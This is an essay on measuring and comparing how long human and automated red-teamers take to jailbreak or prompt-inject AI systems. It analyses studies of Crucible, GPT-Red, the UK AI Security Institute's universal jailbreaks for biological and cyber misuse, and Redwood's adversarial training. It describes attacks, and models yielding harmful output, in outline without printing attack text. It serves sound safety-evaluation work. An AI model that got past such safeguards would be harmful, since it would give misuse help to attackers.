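One expert and three novices run out of time. The experts have four successes (*O*), while the last column adds up to 2.14 (*E*). The test statistic is

*Z = (O − E) / √V*,

where *V* is the variance of the experts' count if the groups are equally good. When people succeed one at a time, each success adds the experts' share of those still trying multiplied by the novices' share, which comes to 1.32 in all. *Z* is therefore 1.62, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 10% of the time. Although 80% of the experts succeeded and only 40% of the novices, the exercise is too small to settle the matter. With ten people in each group and the same pattern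 of times, the probability falls to about 2%. Attackers who give up count for as long as they keep trying, as they do in a Kaplan-Meier curve.

The size of the difference is usually given as a hazard ratio, here the experts' hazard divided by the novices'. A rough estimate from the same figures is *e*^((*O − E*)/*V*), or about 4.1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 23. If the true ratio is a constant *r*, then

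*S(experts) = S(novices)*^*r*

at every moment. With a ratio of 2, for example, a quarter of the experts are still without a success when half of the novices are. If one expert and one novice both keep going until they succeed, the expert finishes first with probability *r/(1 + r)*, or 67%.

If the hazard is constant, a hazard ratio of 2 for experts relative to novices means that experts need half the time. If the hazard grows in proportion to time, perhaps because attackers learn as they go, the same ratio shortens experts' times by only 29%.

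### When the curves cross

A single ratio can mislead if one group is faster at first and the other catches up. Suppose half of the people who attack a chatbot by hand break it, in half an hour on average, and the other half never do. A second group spends the first hour writing a script and then succeeds at a constant rate of 0.5 per hour.

| Hours | Succeeded by hand | Succeeded with a script |
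|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 0% |
| 1 | 43% | 0% |
| 2 | 49% | 39% |
| 3 | 50% | 63% |
| 8 | 50% | 97% |

The hazard ratio for scripts against manual work is zero during the first hour, about 2 just after it and about 100 at three hours. A single hazard ratio would average over these values and depend on when the exercise stops. The log-rank test could also easily fail to detect a large difference between the groups, because the manual group's early lead cancels part of the script group's later one.

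The restricted mean is the average time without a success up to a set limit, so it at least makes the limit explicit. With a two-hour limit, it is 1.25 hours by hand and 1.79 hours with a script. With an eight-hour limit, it is 4.25 hours by hand and 2.94 hours with a script. The better method depends on how long the attacker has, so an organiser should choose the limit before seeing the results.

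Hazard ratios also drift if skill varies within each group, because the faster group loses its best attackers sooner and the measured ratio shrinks.

### What makes a comparison fair

Random assignment is the best protection against comparing unlike groups. Organisers can't assign people to be experts, but they can randomly assign them to work by hand or with a tool. When random assignment is impossible, they can give both groups the same tasks and compare their times task by task.

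Both groups also need the same budget and the same starting knowledge. A group that has read last month's attacks, or practised on an earlier version of the chatbot, has done part of its work before timing starts. Time has to be measured the same way for both groups, and the analysis has to include everyone who tried, with those who failed treated as censored.

The rule for success can unintentionally differ between groups. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports on both automated attacks and a human competition against AI agents. An automated attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's task. A human attack succeeded only if the agent also completed the user's original task, which is harder to achieve. The competition also paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, so some participants had a reason to keep working after they had succeeded. Directly comparing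 success rates or finishing times would therefore understate how well people did.

Task order matters when the same people work both by hand and with a tool. Suppose the tool makes no difference, but practice cuts the time for a second task by 20%. If everyone works by hand first, they take 60 minutes by hand and 48 with the tool, so the tool appears to save time. If half of them start with the tool, both methods average 54 minutes. Balancing the order assumes that practice carries over equally in both directions. An attacker who finds a jailbreak with the tool and then pastes it in by hand breaks that assumption, so the second task has to be a new one.

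Researchers also often compare a tool with the fastest person instead of a typical one. *CAI* (2025), which presents an AI tool for hacking contests, compares the tool's times with those of the first person or team to solve each challenge. On one very easy challenge, the tool took 104 seconds and the fastest humans took 166. The tool also compared well on other single challenges but fell behind on more complex machines. The fastest time depends heavily on how many people tried. If solving times are exponentially distributed with a mean of ten hours, the fastest of 1,000 people takes 36 seconds on average.

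Comparing one expert with the fastest of several participants can hide the value of expertise. In *An Exploratory Study of Hardware Reverse Engineering Technical and Cognitive Processes* (2021), an expert needed 162 minutes to analyse a chip design, and the fastest of eight participants needed 169. The researchers used the expert to check that the task was suitably difficult, which is reasonable, but the similar times don't show that expertise made no difference.

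### The Crucible study

The largest comparison of manual and automated attacks, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), meets few of these conditions. It uses 400 days of logs, up to March 2025, from Crucible, a free platform from the company Dreadnode. Crucible's users attack language models either by typing in a chat window or by writing a program that sends the attacks. The logs cover 1,674 users, 214,271 attempts and 30 challenges.

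Users didn't say whether they had automated their attempts, so the researchers inferred it. They divided each user's attempts at a challenge into sessions, starting a new one after any gap of more than five minutes. Sessions with more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, counted as automated, and those with ten requests or fewer as manual. A statistical classifier and two language models helped sort the rest. The two models often disagreed. Claude 3.7 classed 580 sessions as automated, while GPT-4o classed 881 as automated.

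The study's main unit is the user-challenge pair, which covers everything one user did on one challenge. A pair counted as automated if any of that activity was automated.

| Approach | Pairs | Share solved | Median minutes, solvers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | about 6,300 | 47.6% | 1.5 |
| Automated, including mixed | 347 | 69.5% | 11.6 |
| Automated only | 160 | 76.9% | not given |
| Mixed | 187 | 63.1% | not given |

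Automated attackers succeeded more often than manual solvers but took longer. Mulla and colleagues state that manual solvers were about 5.2 times as fast, although the ratio of their two median times is 7.7.

Automated attacks can succeed more often than manual ones and still have a longer median solve time, because the median leaves out everyone who failed. Imagine 100 people who start attacking a challenge by hand. Fifty solve it within a few minutes. Of the other fifty, forty give up and ten write a script, and seven of those ten succeed after a quarter of an hour. The manual group has solved 50 of 90, or 56%, and the automated group 7 of 10, or 70%. The automated solvers are slower because they all failed by hand first. These figures don't show that the scripts helped. The ten who wrote one may just have been the most persistent, and they might have succeeded by hand in the end.

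Mulla and colleagues similarly warn that someone who can solve a challenge by hand in five minutes has no reason to write a program, so people mainly automate the challenges that are hard to solve by hand. They add that a very quick automated solve may look manual in the logs. Each effect lowers the median time for manual solves or raises it for automated ones, regardless of how fast either method really is.

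This problem is similar to immortal time bias in medical research. A patient counts as treated only if she lives long enough to receive the treatment, which makes the treatment look better than it is. On Crucible, a user who starts by hand has to go without a solution long enough to write a program, which makes automation look slower.

If we include users who gave up and assume they would never have succeeded, the ranking by median reverses. The manual group then has no median time, because its users solved fewer than half of their pairs. The automated group has a median time longer than 11.6 minutes.

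The success rates are also biased, in favour of automation. A user who sends three messages and leaves counts as a manual failure, while a session with 1,001 requests is automated by definition. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0, and more attempts raise the chance of success even if the attacks are no better. The ability to make more attempts is a real advantage for an attacker, but the gap of 22 percentage points also reflects the persistence of the people who write programs.

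Differences in challenge difficulty probably don't explain the gap, because the automated success rate was higher than the manual rate on 25 of the 30 challenges. The manual rate was higher on the other five. Several of the automated rates are based on a handful of users, but the direction is consistent across most challenges.

### Where the averages and medians disagree

The times for single challenges are much less reliable. On whatistheflag4, for example, the median was 3.9 minutes by hand and 25.8 minutes with automation, so manual work looks more than six times as fast. But the average was 321.4 hours by hand and 0.6 hours with automation, so automation looks more than 500 times as fast.

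Most of this comes from how Crucible measures solve time, which runs from a user's first submission to the successful one, including every break. About 87 people solved whatistheflag4 by hand, most of them probably within minutes. If four of them left and came back to solve it nine or ten months later, they alone could raise the average above 300 hours. A few such users hardly change the median, so it better describes a typical solver, though it still excludes the half of users who never solved the challenge.

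Among the 27 challenges with averages for both methods, automation has the lower average on nine and manual work on 18. I would not read much into either count, because a few returning users can determine each one.

Some of the paper's figures also conflict. It reports that automated attackers needed 82 minutes on a challenge called popcorn and manual attackers needed 167, but its table lists no manual solution of popcorn. It also gives a median of 22 minutes for users who solved challenges. That median can't come from the same times as the medians of 1.5 and 11.6 minutes, because the median of two groups combined always lies between their separate medians.

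The logs could support a fairer comparison if an analyst treated every pair as manual until its first automated session began and as automated from then on. At each success, the analyst would compare only people who had spent the same time on the same challenge. This would remove the immortal time bias and include the users who failed. It would not correct for differences between people who write programs and those who don't, which would require random assignment.

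### Experts, novices and a novice with an AI tool

Researchers who compare people by skill define skill in different ways. *Battle Ground* (2023) sorted ten members of a university's hacking team by their experience in hacking contests: up to a year for beginners, one to three years for intermediates and more than three for advanced players. Other researchers let people rate their own skill. A beginner on a university team may be much more skilled than a self-described beginner in a public survey.

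In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner and Wachter (2026) asked 29 people who had tried the challenges of a national hacking contest in Austria how long each challenge had taken. They compared these self-reported times with those of one main subject, a computer science student new to hacking contests, who attempted the same challenges with the CAI tool.

| Challenge | Beginners | Intermediates | Advanced | Experts | All respondents | Main subject |
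|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorpoFeed | 3.0 | 1.69 | 1.0 | 0.62 | 1.78 | 7.0 |
| Cyber-Gateway | – | 0.95 | – | 0.1 | 0.83 | 1.0 |
| Nokia | 5.12 | 1.67 | – | 1.0 | 2.29 | 1.0 |
| KDF_Dream | – | 4.0 | – | 1.0 | 3.25 | 10.0, unsolved |
| 60-seconds-to-flag | – | 7.67 | – | – | 7.67 | 4.0 |

The figures are average hours. As expected, experts were faster than intermediates on all four challenges that both groups attempted, by factors from 1.7 to 9.5. But the groups are tiny. Three experts attempted CorpoFeed, and each of the other expert figures comes from one person. Respondents also reported their times from memory, long after the contest.

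The average times seem to include people who failed. On KDF_Dream, three intermediates averaged 4.0 hours and one expert took 1.0, and averaging all four people's times gives the reported overall figure of 3.25. But according to the paper's breakdown by skill, only one of the three intermediates solved the challenge. The other two gave up, and their hours are counted as if they had succeeded. The solve rates for this challenge are also inconsistent, because the paper gives an overall rate of 25% while its breakdown by skill implies that two of the four people solved it.

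The main subject solved four of the five challenges and beat the respondents' average on two. On CorpoFeed she took about four times as long as they did, partly because the tool couldn't operate a program she needed, so she had to do that step by hand. She gave up on KDF_Dream after ten hours and twenty attempts.

Schachner and Wachter put more weight on her time per attempt, which was below the respondents' average on every challenge. This is a poor measure of speed because quick failures lower it as much as quick successes do. Her ten hours on KDF_Dream averaged half an hour per attempt, compared with 1.65 hours for the respondents, so she appears more than three times as fast on a challenge she never solved.

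A person who had never entered a hacking contest solved four challenges of varying difficulty with an AI tool, using language models that are now well out of date. Her case shows that this is possible, but we can't tell from her times how much the tool contributed, because there are no times for her without it. She also had about six years of experience with computer systems, practised on other challenges first and is one of the paper's two authors. More than half of the respondents used AI for parts of their work too.

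A study of one person can still be an experiment. If she attempted ten matched challenges, a random draw could pick the five she did with the tool in 252 ways. If the tool had no effect on her times, there would be only a 1 in 252 chance that the draw picked exactly her five fastest. That result would be good evidence that the tool helps her, but not that it would help anyone else.

### Efficiency without a stopwatch

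Moneva, Ruiter and Meinsma (2024), in *Criminal expertise and hacking efficiency*, used a larger sample and more controlled conditions. They gave 69 students of IT security and software engineering in The Hague an hour to deface a website they had deliberately built with weaknesses. Every student attacked the same site on the same kind of computer, while software recorded every keystroke and mouse click. Each student received a €10 voucher, or €20 if their attack succeeded.

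Moneva and colleagues measured students' efficiency by their progress through the cyber kill chain, not by their speed. The chain is a standard list of seven phases that begins with research on the target and ends with the attacker's final goal. Students scored well if they moved forward through the phases without repeating any or going back. The researchers expected students with more hacking experience and IT skill to score higher, and they concluded from the results that the link between expertise and efficiency found in research on burglars may also apply to hackers.

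Unlike timing, this approach gives every student a score, including those who failed within the hour, so the comparison doesn't depend on a few solvers. Its weakness is that it assumes the straight path is the most efficient. A student who jumps between phases and succeeds in ten minutes could score lower than one who works through them in order and runs out of time. Moneva and colleagues cite earlier research that found some financially motivated hackers were fast and unsophisticated while others were slow and sophisticated.

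The students also filled in the questionnaire about their experience and skills after the attack, so how well it went may have influenced some of their answers. The study compares different people at one point in time, so it can't show that any of them became more efficient through practice. People who were already methodical may instead have been more drawn to hacking.

### GPT-Red against human attackers

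In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a language model that it claimed was far better than people at prompt injection. GPT-Red learned to attack by playing against other models while they learned to resist it. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that its training took about as much computing as a late stage of training for OpenAI's recent main models.

GPT-Red was compared with people on scenarios from the indirect prompt injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran in late 2025. It wrote new attacks to replace the human-written ones, and these were tested on GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and humans in 13%.

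The 13% is plausibly the success rate of a typical human-written attack, since Wallace and colleagues describe the measure as an average attack success rate. If so, a red team that pools its best attacks would do better. The figure is almost certainly not the share of scenarios that the participants broke together, because in the original competition they broke even the most resistant model, which wasn't GPT-5.1, in 35% of scenarios.

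Access to the target also made a large difference. GPT-Red could try out attacks on the defending model and revise them before submitting one. Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, which lacks GPT-Red's special training. When it had to write a single attack without trying it out, it did about as well as the humans. When it could query the defender, it did much better and moved well up the ranking. People in the competition could also see replies and try again, but they chose how much effort to spend on each model. GPT-5.1 was included only in the last wave and drew fewer attempts than the others.

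The attackers also had unequal prior knowledge. The scenarios were new to GPT-Red, but it had trained against a range of OpenAI's earlier models, while participants in the competition didn't know which model they were attacking. This difference matters for the broader claim that GPT-Red is more skilled, but not if OpenAI just wants to know which attacker finds more weaknesses in its own models.

Wallace and colleagues caution that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, because people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering a new class of attack. But a strategy of the same name had the highest success rate of the 27 that Dziemian and colleagues identified in the human competition, so it is hard to credit the discovery to either people or GPT-Red.

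These results don't show who is faster, because the comparison includes no times for people and a time can't be inferred from a success rate. For example, if attempts are independent, an attacker that succeeds in 84% of attempts and needs ten hours for each averages about 12 hours per success, while one that succeeds in 13% and needs ten minutes for each averages about 77 minutes. If the times were swapped, the first attacker would be about 390 times as fast as the second. GPT-Red may well be much faster than people, since it is a program, but that would have to be measured.

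The paper's closest equivalent to a speed comparison is between two automated attackers, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5. Each attempted ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, and the paper plots their successes against the amount of text they generated. Both progressed at a similar rate on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept progressing. The hazard ratio would be near 1 at the start and much higher later, so a single value would hide this difference. Each attacker had only three runs. Both could also carry lessons from one task to the next, so the curves reflect practice as well as skill.

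Human performance may also have changed. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), organisers have repeated the competition several times during 2026, so regular participants have had months of further practice. The newer rounds could supply a more current human baseline, preferably one that records how long attacks took.

### Attacks assembled by an expert or at random

FAR.AI's leaderboard isolates one part of expertise, knowing which jailbreak techniques to combine. Timm and colleagues started from a library of 67 building blocks for jailbreaks. A program combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer chose combinations from the same library for another 500. Both sets were tested on the same models and had to meet the same standard for a universal jailbreak.

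| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Because the expert set was half the size, the raw counts understate the difference. Per attack, the expert was 12 times as successful against Grok 4.5 and 26 times as successful against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert had to spread the attacks evenly across the main types in the library and didn't tailor them to any model, so the expert might have done even better without these limits.

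Timm and colleagues conclude that expert guidance made attacks on known weak points more efficient but didn't reveal new ones. Across the ten combinations of these two models and five risk domains, expert attacks nearly always did best where random attacks did best (a rank correlation of 0.93). The conclusion applies to an expert limited to a fixed library, who couldn't invent a new kind of attack and so had little chance of finding a new kind of weakness.

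These figures count attacks, and the report doesn't include how long the expert worked. Random search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at an average cost of $58. At $100 an hour, that would cover 35 minutes of an expert's time, so the expert is cheaper only if choosing and testing combinations takes less than 35 minutes per jailbreak found. This seems likely, given 385 successes in 500 attacks, but an organiser would need the expert's hours to be sure. The organiser would also need more than one expert, because these figures don't show how much experts differ.

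The comparison also fails on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but here because no attack succeeded. With zero successes in 500 attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, and with zero in 1,000, about 0.3%. The expert could therefore be many times better than chance against these models, or no better at all. Comparing two groups of attackers requires a target that at least one of them can break.

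## Comparing systems by how long they resist attack

In its trends report of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute describes testing the safeguards of two unnamed leading systems released six months apart. Its experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse on the earlier system and over 7 hours to find one on the later system.

Seven hours is 42 times 10 minutes, which the Institute rounds to a 40-fold difference in expert effort. When the UK government announced the report, it called this a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. The Institute's other results show that new AI models in general are not 40 times harder to break, though a reader could easily conclude that they are.

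### How much the times vary

The Institute found much less progress for some companies' models and for requests outside biology. Xander Davies, who leads the Institute's red team, gave rough times for both comparisons in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | about 40 |
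| Recent models from different companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| One model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |

The choice of request changed how long a single model resisted attack almost as much as six months of progress did. Comparing the earlier system's 10 minutes with the newer model's 10 minutes outside biology would suggest no progress.

Companies cause much of this variation by concentrating their safeguards on a few dangerous subjects, and some of their monitors cover only one. The Institute also notes that a subject with few harmless uses is easier to defend, because the company can block more without hindering ordinary users. Safeguards can have gaps even within one kind of misuse, and some models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

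Greater intelligence doesn't seem to protect a model much from attack. According to Davies, people used to think that smarter models might understand the situation well enough to resist jailbreaks. The Institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with their resistance to attacks from the 2025 agent competition. The scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can even be easier to attack if its monitor is much less capable.

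Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have improved least at resisting attack. An attacker can easily remove the model's trained refusals and run it without any monitor, and the developer can't fix copies that people already have. The Institute's experts broke open-weight models about as fast as they broke poorly defended closed systems.

An attacker who only wants the information can use the least protected system that has it. If one model takes 5 hours to break and another with the same knowledge takes 30 minutes, the attacker needs only 30 minutes. The Institute says, citing outside data, that open models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones. A well-defended closed system may therefore keep a dangerous capability out of easy reach for only about that long. The Institute argues that the delay is still worthwhile because it gives others time to prepare.

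### Later times, from 2026

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the safety report it published with the model in April 2026, gives a newer time from the Institute, whose experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks. The jailbreak worked on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acts as an agent. In May, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the Institute's team had got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. This is almost certainly the same test, so it shouldn't count as a second measurement.

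The drop from seven hours to six doesn't mean that safeguards got weaker, because the seven hours were for biology and the six were for hacking. Hacking is harder to safeguard against because people who protect computers ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. Six hours may be a big improvement for hacking, since Davies's team once needed only about 10 minutes for requests outside biology. But the 10 minutes may have been for another company's model and a different kind of request.

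The six-hour figure also doesn't apply to the product customers received. OpenAI changed the safeguards after it learned of the jailbreak, but a configuration problem in the version it provided kept the Institute from checking the final safeguards. In separate campaigns with outside red-teamers, OpenAI found that the final version blocked every verified serious cyber jailbreak. That result doesn't show how long it would take to find a new one.

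OpenAI gives no exact time for GPT-5.6, tested from June 2026, but the Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, often within hours. Unlike a real attacker, its experts could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and could see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. OpenAI calls the similar access it gave four private red-teaming organisations unprecedented, so these times aren't comparable with the six hours for GPT-5.5. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks the Institute reported, but the Institute expects more testing to reveal similar ones.

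OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks automatically. The best one it found succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks at first and on none after repairs. The Institute's experts may have attacked versions without some of those repairs, but the contrast still suggests that a system can withstand automated search for a very long time and human experts for only hours.

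OpenAI's later model, Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who picked attacks at random from those tests would need about 12 tries to avoid a refusal, instead of 2.4. This fivefold difference isn't comparable to the Institute's 40-fold one, because an expert who invents a new attack isn't picking from OpenAI's tests, and refusals are only one layer of the safeguards.

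### Is the later system 40 times harder to break?

The 40-fold figure describes the two systems themselves only if the experts had the same goal and were equally well equipped in both tests. Their hours must also reflect the effort a real adversary would need for an attack, and one measurement per system must be enough.

The goals match well, since both attacks were for biological misuse and had to work across many requests. They also succeeded about equally often. The Institute cautions that its measure doesn't capture whether the answers were accurate or usable by a novice, so equally successful attacks aren't necessarily equally dangerous.

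The experts used an already public weakness on the earlier system but had to develop a new jailbreak for the later one. The 40-fold figure therefore compares the time to reuse an attack with the time to discover one. If the public attack had originally taken 3 hours to discover, discovery would have taken only 2.3 times as long on the later system. If it had taken 7 hours, the two systems would have been equally hard to break from scratch, and the whole difference would come from somebody having published an attack on the earlier one.

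The team had also gained experience between the tests, which were six months apart. Davies says that whenever defenders make progress, his team responds with more sophisticated attacks. OpenAI reports that the Institute sent it more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports during one period of joint testing. If practice had doubled the team's speed, the later test would have taken 14 hours without that practice, and the ratio would be 84 instead of 42. Experience therefore probably hides some of the difference between the systems, while reuse probably exaggerates it.

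When the same team attacks a series of systems, its experience affects how long each attack takes. OpenAI notes that its outside red-teamers return for successive launches and build up knowledge of its models and safeguards. An organiser could check how much faster a team has become by giving it, along with each new system, an older one that it has never attacked.

### What an expert's hours are worth

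At $100 an hour, 10 minutes of an expert's time costs $17 and 7 hours cost $700. A well-funded group could easily afford either. For a novice, the gap between the two times could be much wider than 40-fold, because few of the people who can copy a published attack can invent one. If a novice needed 20 minutes to copy the public attack and 200 hours to develop a new one, the ratio would be 600. The Institute also expects a novice to need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack.

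Counting experts' hours also leaves out the work that machines do for them. When The New York Times visited the Institute, four experts were using a custom algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts, until it gave instructions for making a biological weapon. An attacker might need many more hours without such a tool, or fewer with a better one. If the experts' tools improved between the two tests, their hours would understate how much harder the later system was to break.

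### One measurement per system

The two times could also differ partly by luck. Suppose the hazard is constant, so the time to break each system follows an exponential distribution. Even if the systems were equally hard to break, there would be about a 5% chance that one time would be at least 42 times the other. The table shows how precisely a measured ratio of 42 would estimate the true ratio of the average times.

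| Independent successes on each system | 95% confidence interval for the ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to about 1,600 |
| 5 | 11 to 156 |
| 10 | 17 to 103 |
| 20 | 22 to 79 |

With one success on each system, the data are compatible with anything from almost no difference to a more than thousandfold difference. This range is somewhat too wide, because the time needed to apply a known attack is more predictable than the time needed to find a new one. If the known attack always took 10 minutes on the earlier system, only the 7 hours on the later system would be uncertain, and the interval for the ratio would run from about 11 to 1,700. On that assumption, the later system was clearly harder for this team, starting from what was public at the time, but the factor of 40 is still close to a guess.

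The choice of systems also affects the comparison. The Institute has studied more than 30 systems and presents these two as an example of progress, but a reader who sees only one pair can't tell how typical it is. If a team tested ten equally hard systems, again with exponentially distributed times, there would be an even chance that the longest time was at least 39 times the shortest. The Institute didn't necessarily pick its two most extreme results, and it acknowledges that progress can look rapid or very slow depending on the systems and subjects measured.

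### Why closing known routes still counts

A company could reply that real attackers also start from what is public. If it blocks every known jailbreak, they have to find a new one, which takes more effort than reusing an old one, however long discovery takes. On this view, it is reasonable to compare reuse with discovery, because the company wanted to force attackers to switch from the first to the second.

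This is a good reply, but it means that the 7 hours depend on what was public on the day of the test as well as on the system. If someone published the new jailbreak, the next attacker might need only 10 minutes on the later system too, until the company blocked it. The company would keep its advantage only if it found and blocked published jailbreaks before attackers could use them.

Davies calls the time his team needs to find an attack a "pretty rough metric" and says they are working on better ones. The two tests support little more than his own conclusion, that the change from 10 minutes to 7 hours is real progress but developers are still a long way from stopping dedicated adversaries.

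### Forty red-teamers and five versions of one model

A more controlled comparison changes only one thing about a system. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tests whether o1-preview, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, resists attack better when it uses more computing for its reasoning.

Zaremba and colleagues had 40 red-teamers attack the model at five levels of compute. The red-teamers tried to get content that OpenAI's policies forbid in four categories: erotic content, extremist content, illegal acts and self-harm. They didn't know which level they were attacking, and the researchers randomized the order of the levels and rotated people between batches of work. The red-teamers continued until they had 20 successful prompts for each level, and reviewers checked that these were varied and serious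 enough. The researchers counted the attempts per success, then tried each successful prompt on the four other levels, so each level was also tested with 80 prompts written for the others.

| Level of computing | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Share of other levels' prompts that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

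Attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest computing level as at the lowest. If each attempt at a given level has the same chance of success, the 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from roughly 1.1 to 3.9. More computing probably helped, though perhaps not by much. The differences among the three middle levels are too small to distinguish from chance. Even the gap between levels 4 and 5 could be due to chance, since the interval for that ratio runs from roughly 0.8 to 2.7 and so includes 1.

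By the share of prompts that worked, the top three levels were about equally robust. This measure is slightly biased because the levels were tested on different sets of prompts. Levels 1 and 5 shared 60 of their 80 prompts. The other 20 at level 1 had worked against the model at its highest level, while the other 20 at level 5 had worked against it at its lowest. Attacks transfer more easily from hard systems to easy ones, so this difference could have widened the measured gap between levels 1 and 5. Comparing only the 60 shared prompts would be fairer.

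This design avoids most of the problems with the Institute's pair. The same group of people attacked every level with the same goals, and they didn't know which level was hardest, so they couldn't save their best efforts for it. Practice should have helped about equally at all five levels. The researchers also had 20 successes for each level instead of one.

Even with a random order, red-teamers could reuse an idea from one level at the next. They would then need fewer attempts at the level they attack second, which would make the levels look more alike than they are. The review for variety probably limited this reuse. Counting attempts may also understate the benefit of more computing, because a model that reasons for longer usually takes longer to answer, so each attempt takes the attacker more time.

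The results apply to individual prompts against one model, so they don't show how much longer finding a universal jailbreak would take. In the paper's automated tests, more computing also helped much less when it wasn't clear what counted as a violation. In those cases, attackers could reword a request until answering it arguably broke no rule. A longer time to success may therefore depend as much on a clear definition of success as on a better defence.

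### Contractors before and after training

An older experiment shows how a well-measured difference can still mislead. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built a classifier that checked continuations of short pieces of fiction and was meant to reject any in which somebody got hurt. Contractors attacked it by writing continuations that included an injury but that the classifier passed as safe. The researchers then trained the classifier on these failures, a method called adversarial training.

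The researchers measured how much longer contractors needed to fool the classifier after this training. Some worked by hand, while others had a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. The table gives the average minutes per successful attack, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Method | Before training | After training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) | 2.2 |
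| With the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) | 2.0 |

Ziegler and colleagues calculated these times for the tool by dividing the total time contractors spent, including time on failed attempts, by the number of successes. If the hazard is constant, this is also the right way to handle censored attempts. For example, 100 hours of work and 300 successes give 20 minutes per success, even if some contractors found nothing.

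In the main experiment, which used the tool, the researchers randomly assigned each contractor to one of four versions of the classifier every day, without telling them which. The researchers allotted about the same amount of time to each version, rather than collecting the same number of successes, because differences between contractors could otherwise have distorted the comparison. Two other contractors checked every claimed success, and a third decided if they disagreed. The final set contains about 1,330 confirmed successes, which is why the intervals for the tool are narrow.

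The tool cut the time by about 35% before training and 41% after it, but the ratio between the times for the two versions of the classifier hardly changed. With the same method before and after training, the time roughly doubled. Comparing 20 minutes by hand before training with 26 minutes with the tool afterward would have shown an increase of only 30%. The similar ratios suggest that a ratio may apply more widely than the times themselves, at least when both sides use the same tools.

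However, the successful attacks weren't equally serious. One of the researchers rated ten attacks on each classifier, without knowing which classifier they were from, and found those on the trained classifier somewhat milder. The worst attack in the sample for the untrained classifier mentioned a lost hand, while the worst for the trained one only implied that a character's father had died earlier. Contractors took twice as long to find these milder attacks, and the ratio might have been higher than 2 if they had needed equally serious ones.

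The improvement may also have been narrower than it looked. Later that year, Ziegler (writing as dmz, 2022) suspected in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks. Many contractors had found simple tactics and used them repeatedly. Training against those tactics would slow down the same contractors without making the classifier much safer against anyone else. The training also hadn't reduced the failure rate on randomly chosen stories.

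After the paper came out, a colleague using the tool took around 40 minutes to find a very obvious failure, in which a character's eyes explode. That time can't be compared directly with the contractors' 26 minutes, because it comes from a single search by a researcher who wanted a severe example. But the result was a bad sign for a classifier meant to prevent every such failure, and dmz regretted that the team's first announcement had been too positive.

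A doubling in the time it takes to break a system is therefore good evidence about the attackers in the experiment and weaker evidence about others. Zaremba and colleagues avoided part of this problem because they didn't train o1-preview on the attacks they studied. An organiser who trains a system on a team's attacks should have new people with different tactics attack it afterward.

### What to publish with an attack time

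To make an attack time comparable across systems, a report should state who attacked, what they already knew, what access they had, what counted as success, how time was measured and how many people tried independently. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card gives a six-hour figure but leaves out much of this information.

| Information | In the system card | What a reader would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Expert red-teamers at the Institute | How many there were, and their experience |
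| Prior knowledge | Not stated | Which earlier jailbreaks they could start from |
| Goal | A jailbreak that worked on all of OpenAI's malicious cyber queries | How many queries there were, and how strictly the answers were graded |
| Access | A version that OpenAI provided, whose safeguards it later changed | What the experts could see of the safeguards |
| Clock | Six hours of expert red-teaming | Whether these are person-hours, and how much computing the experts used |
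| Independent attempts | One jailbreak | Whether anyone else tried separately, and for how long |

The missing details can change the figure a lot. If four experts each worked the full six hours, they spent 24 person-hours. If they began with a jailbreak for GPT-5.4 and adapted it, the six hours are closer to the time it takes to reuse an attack than to find one.

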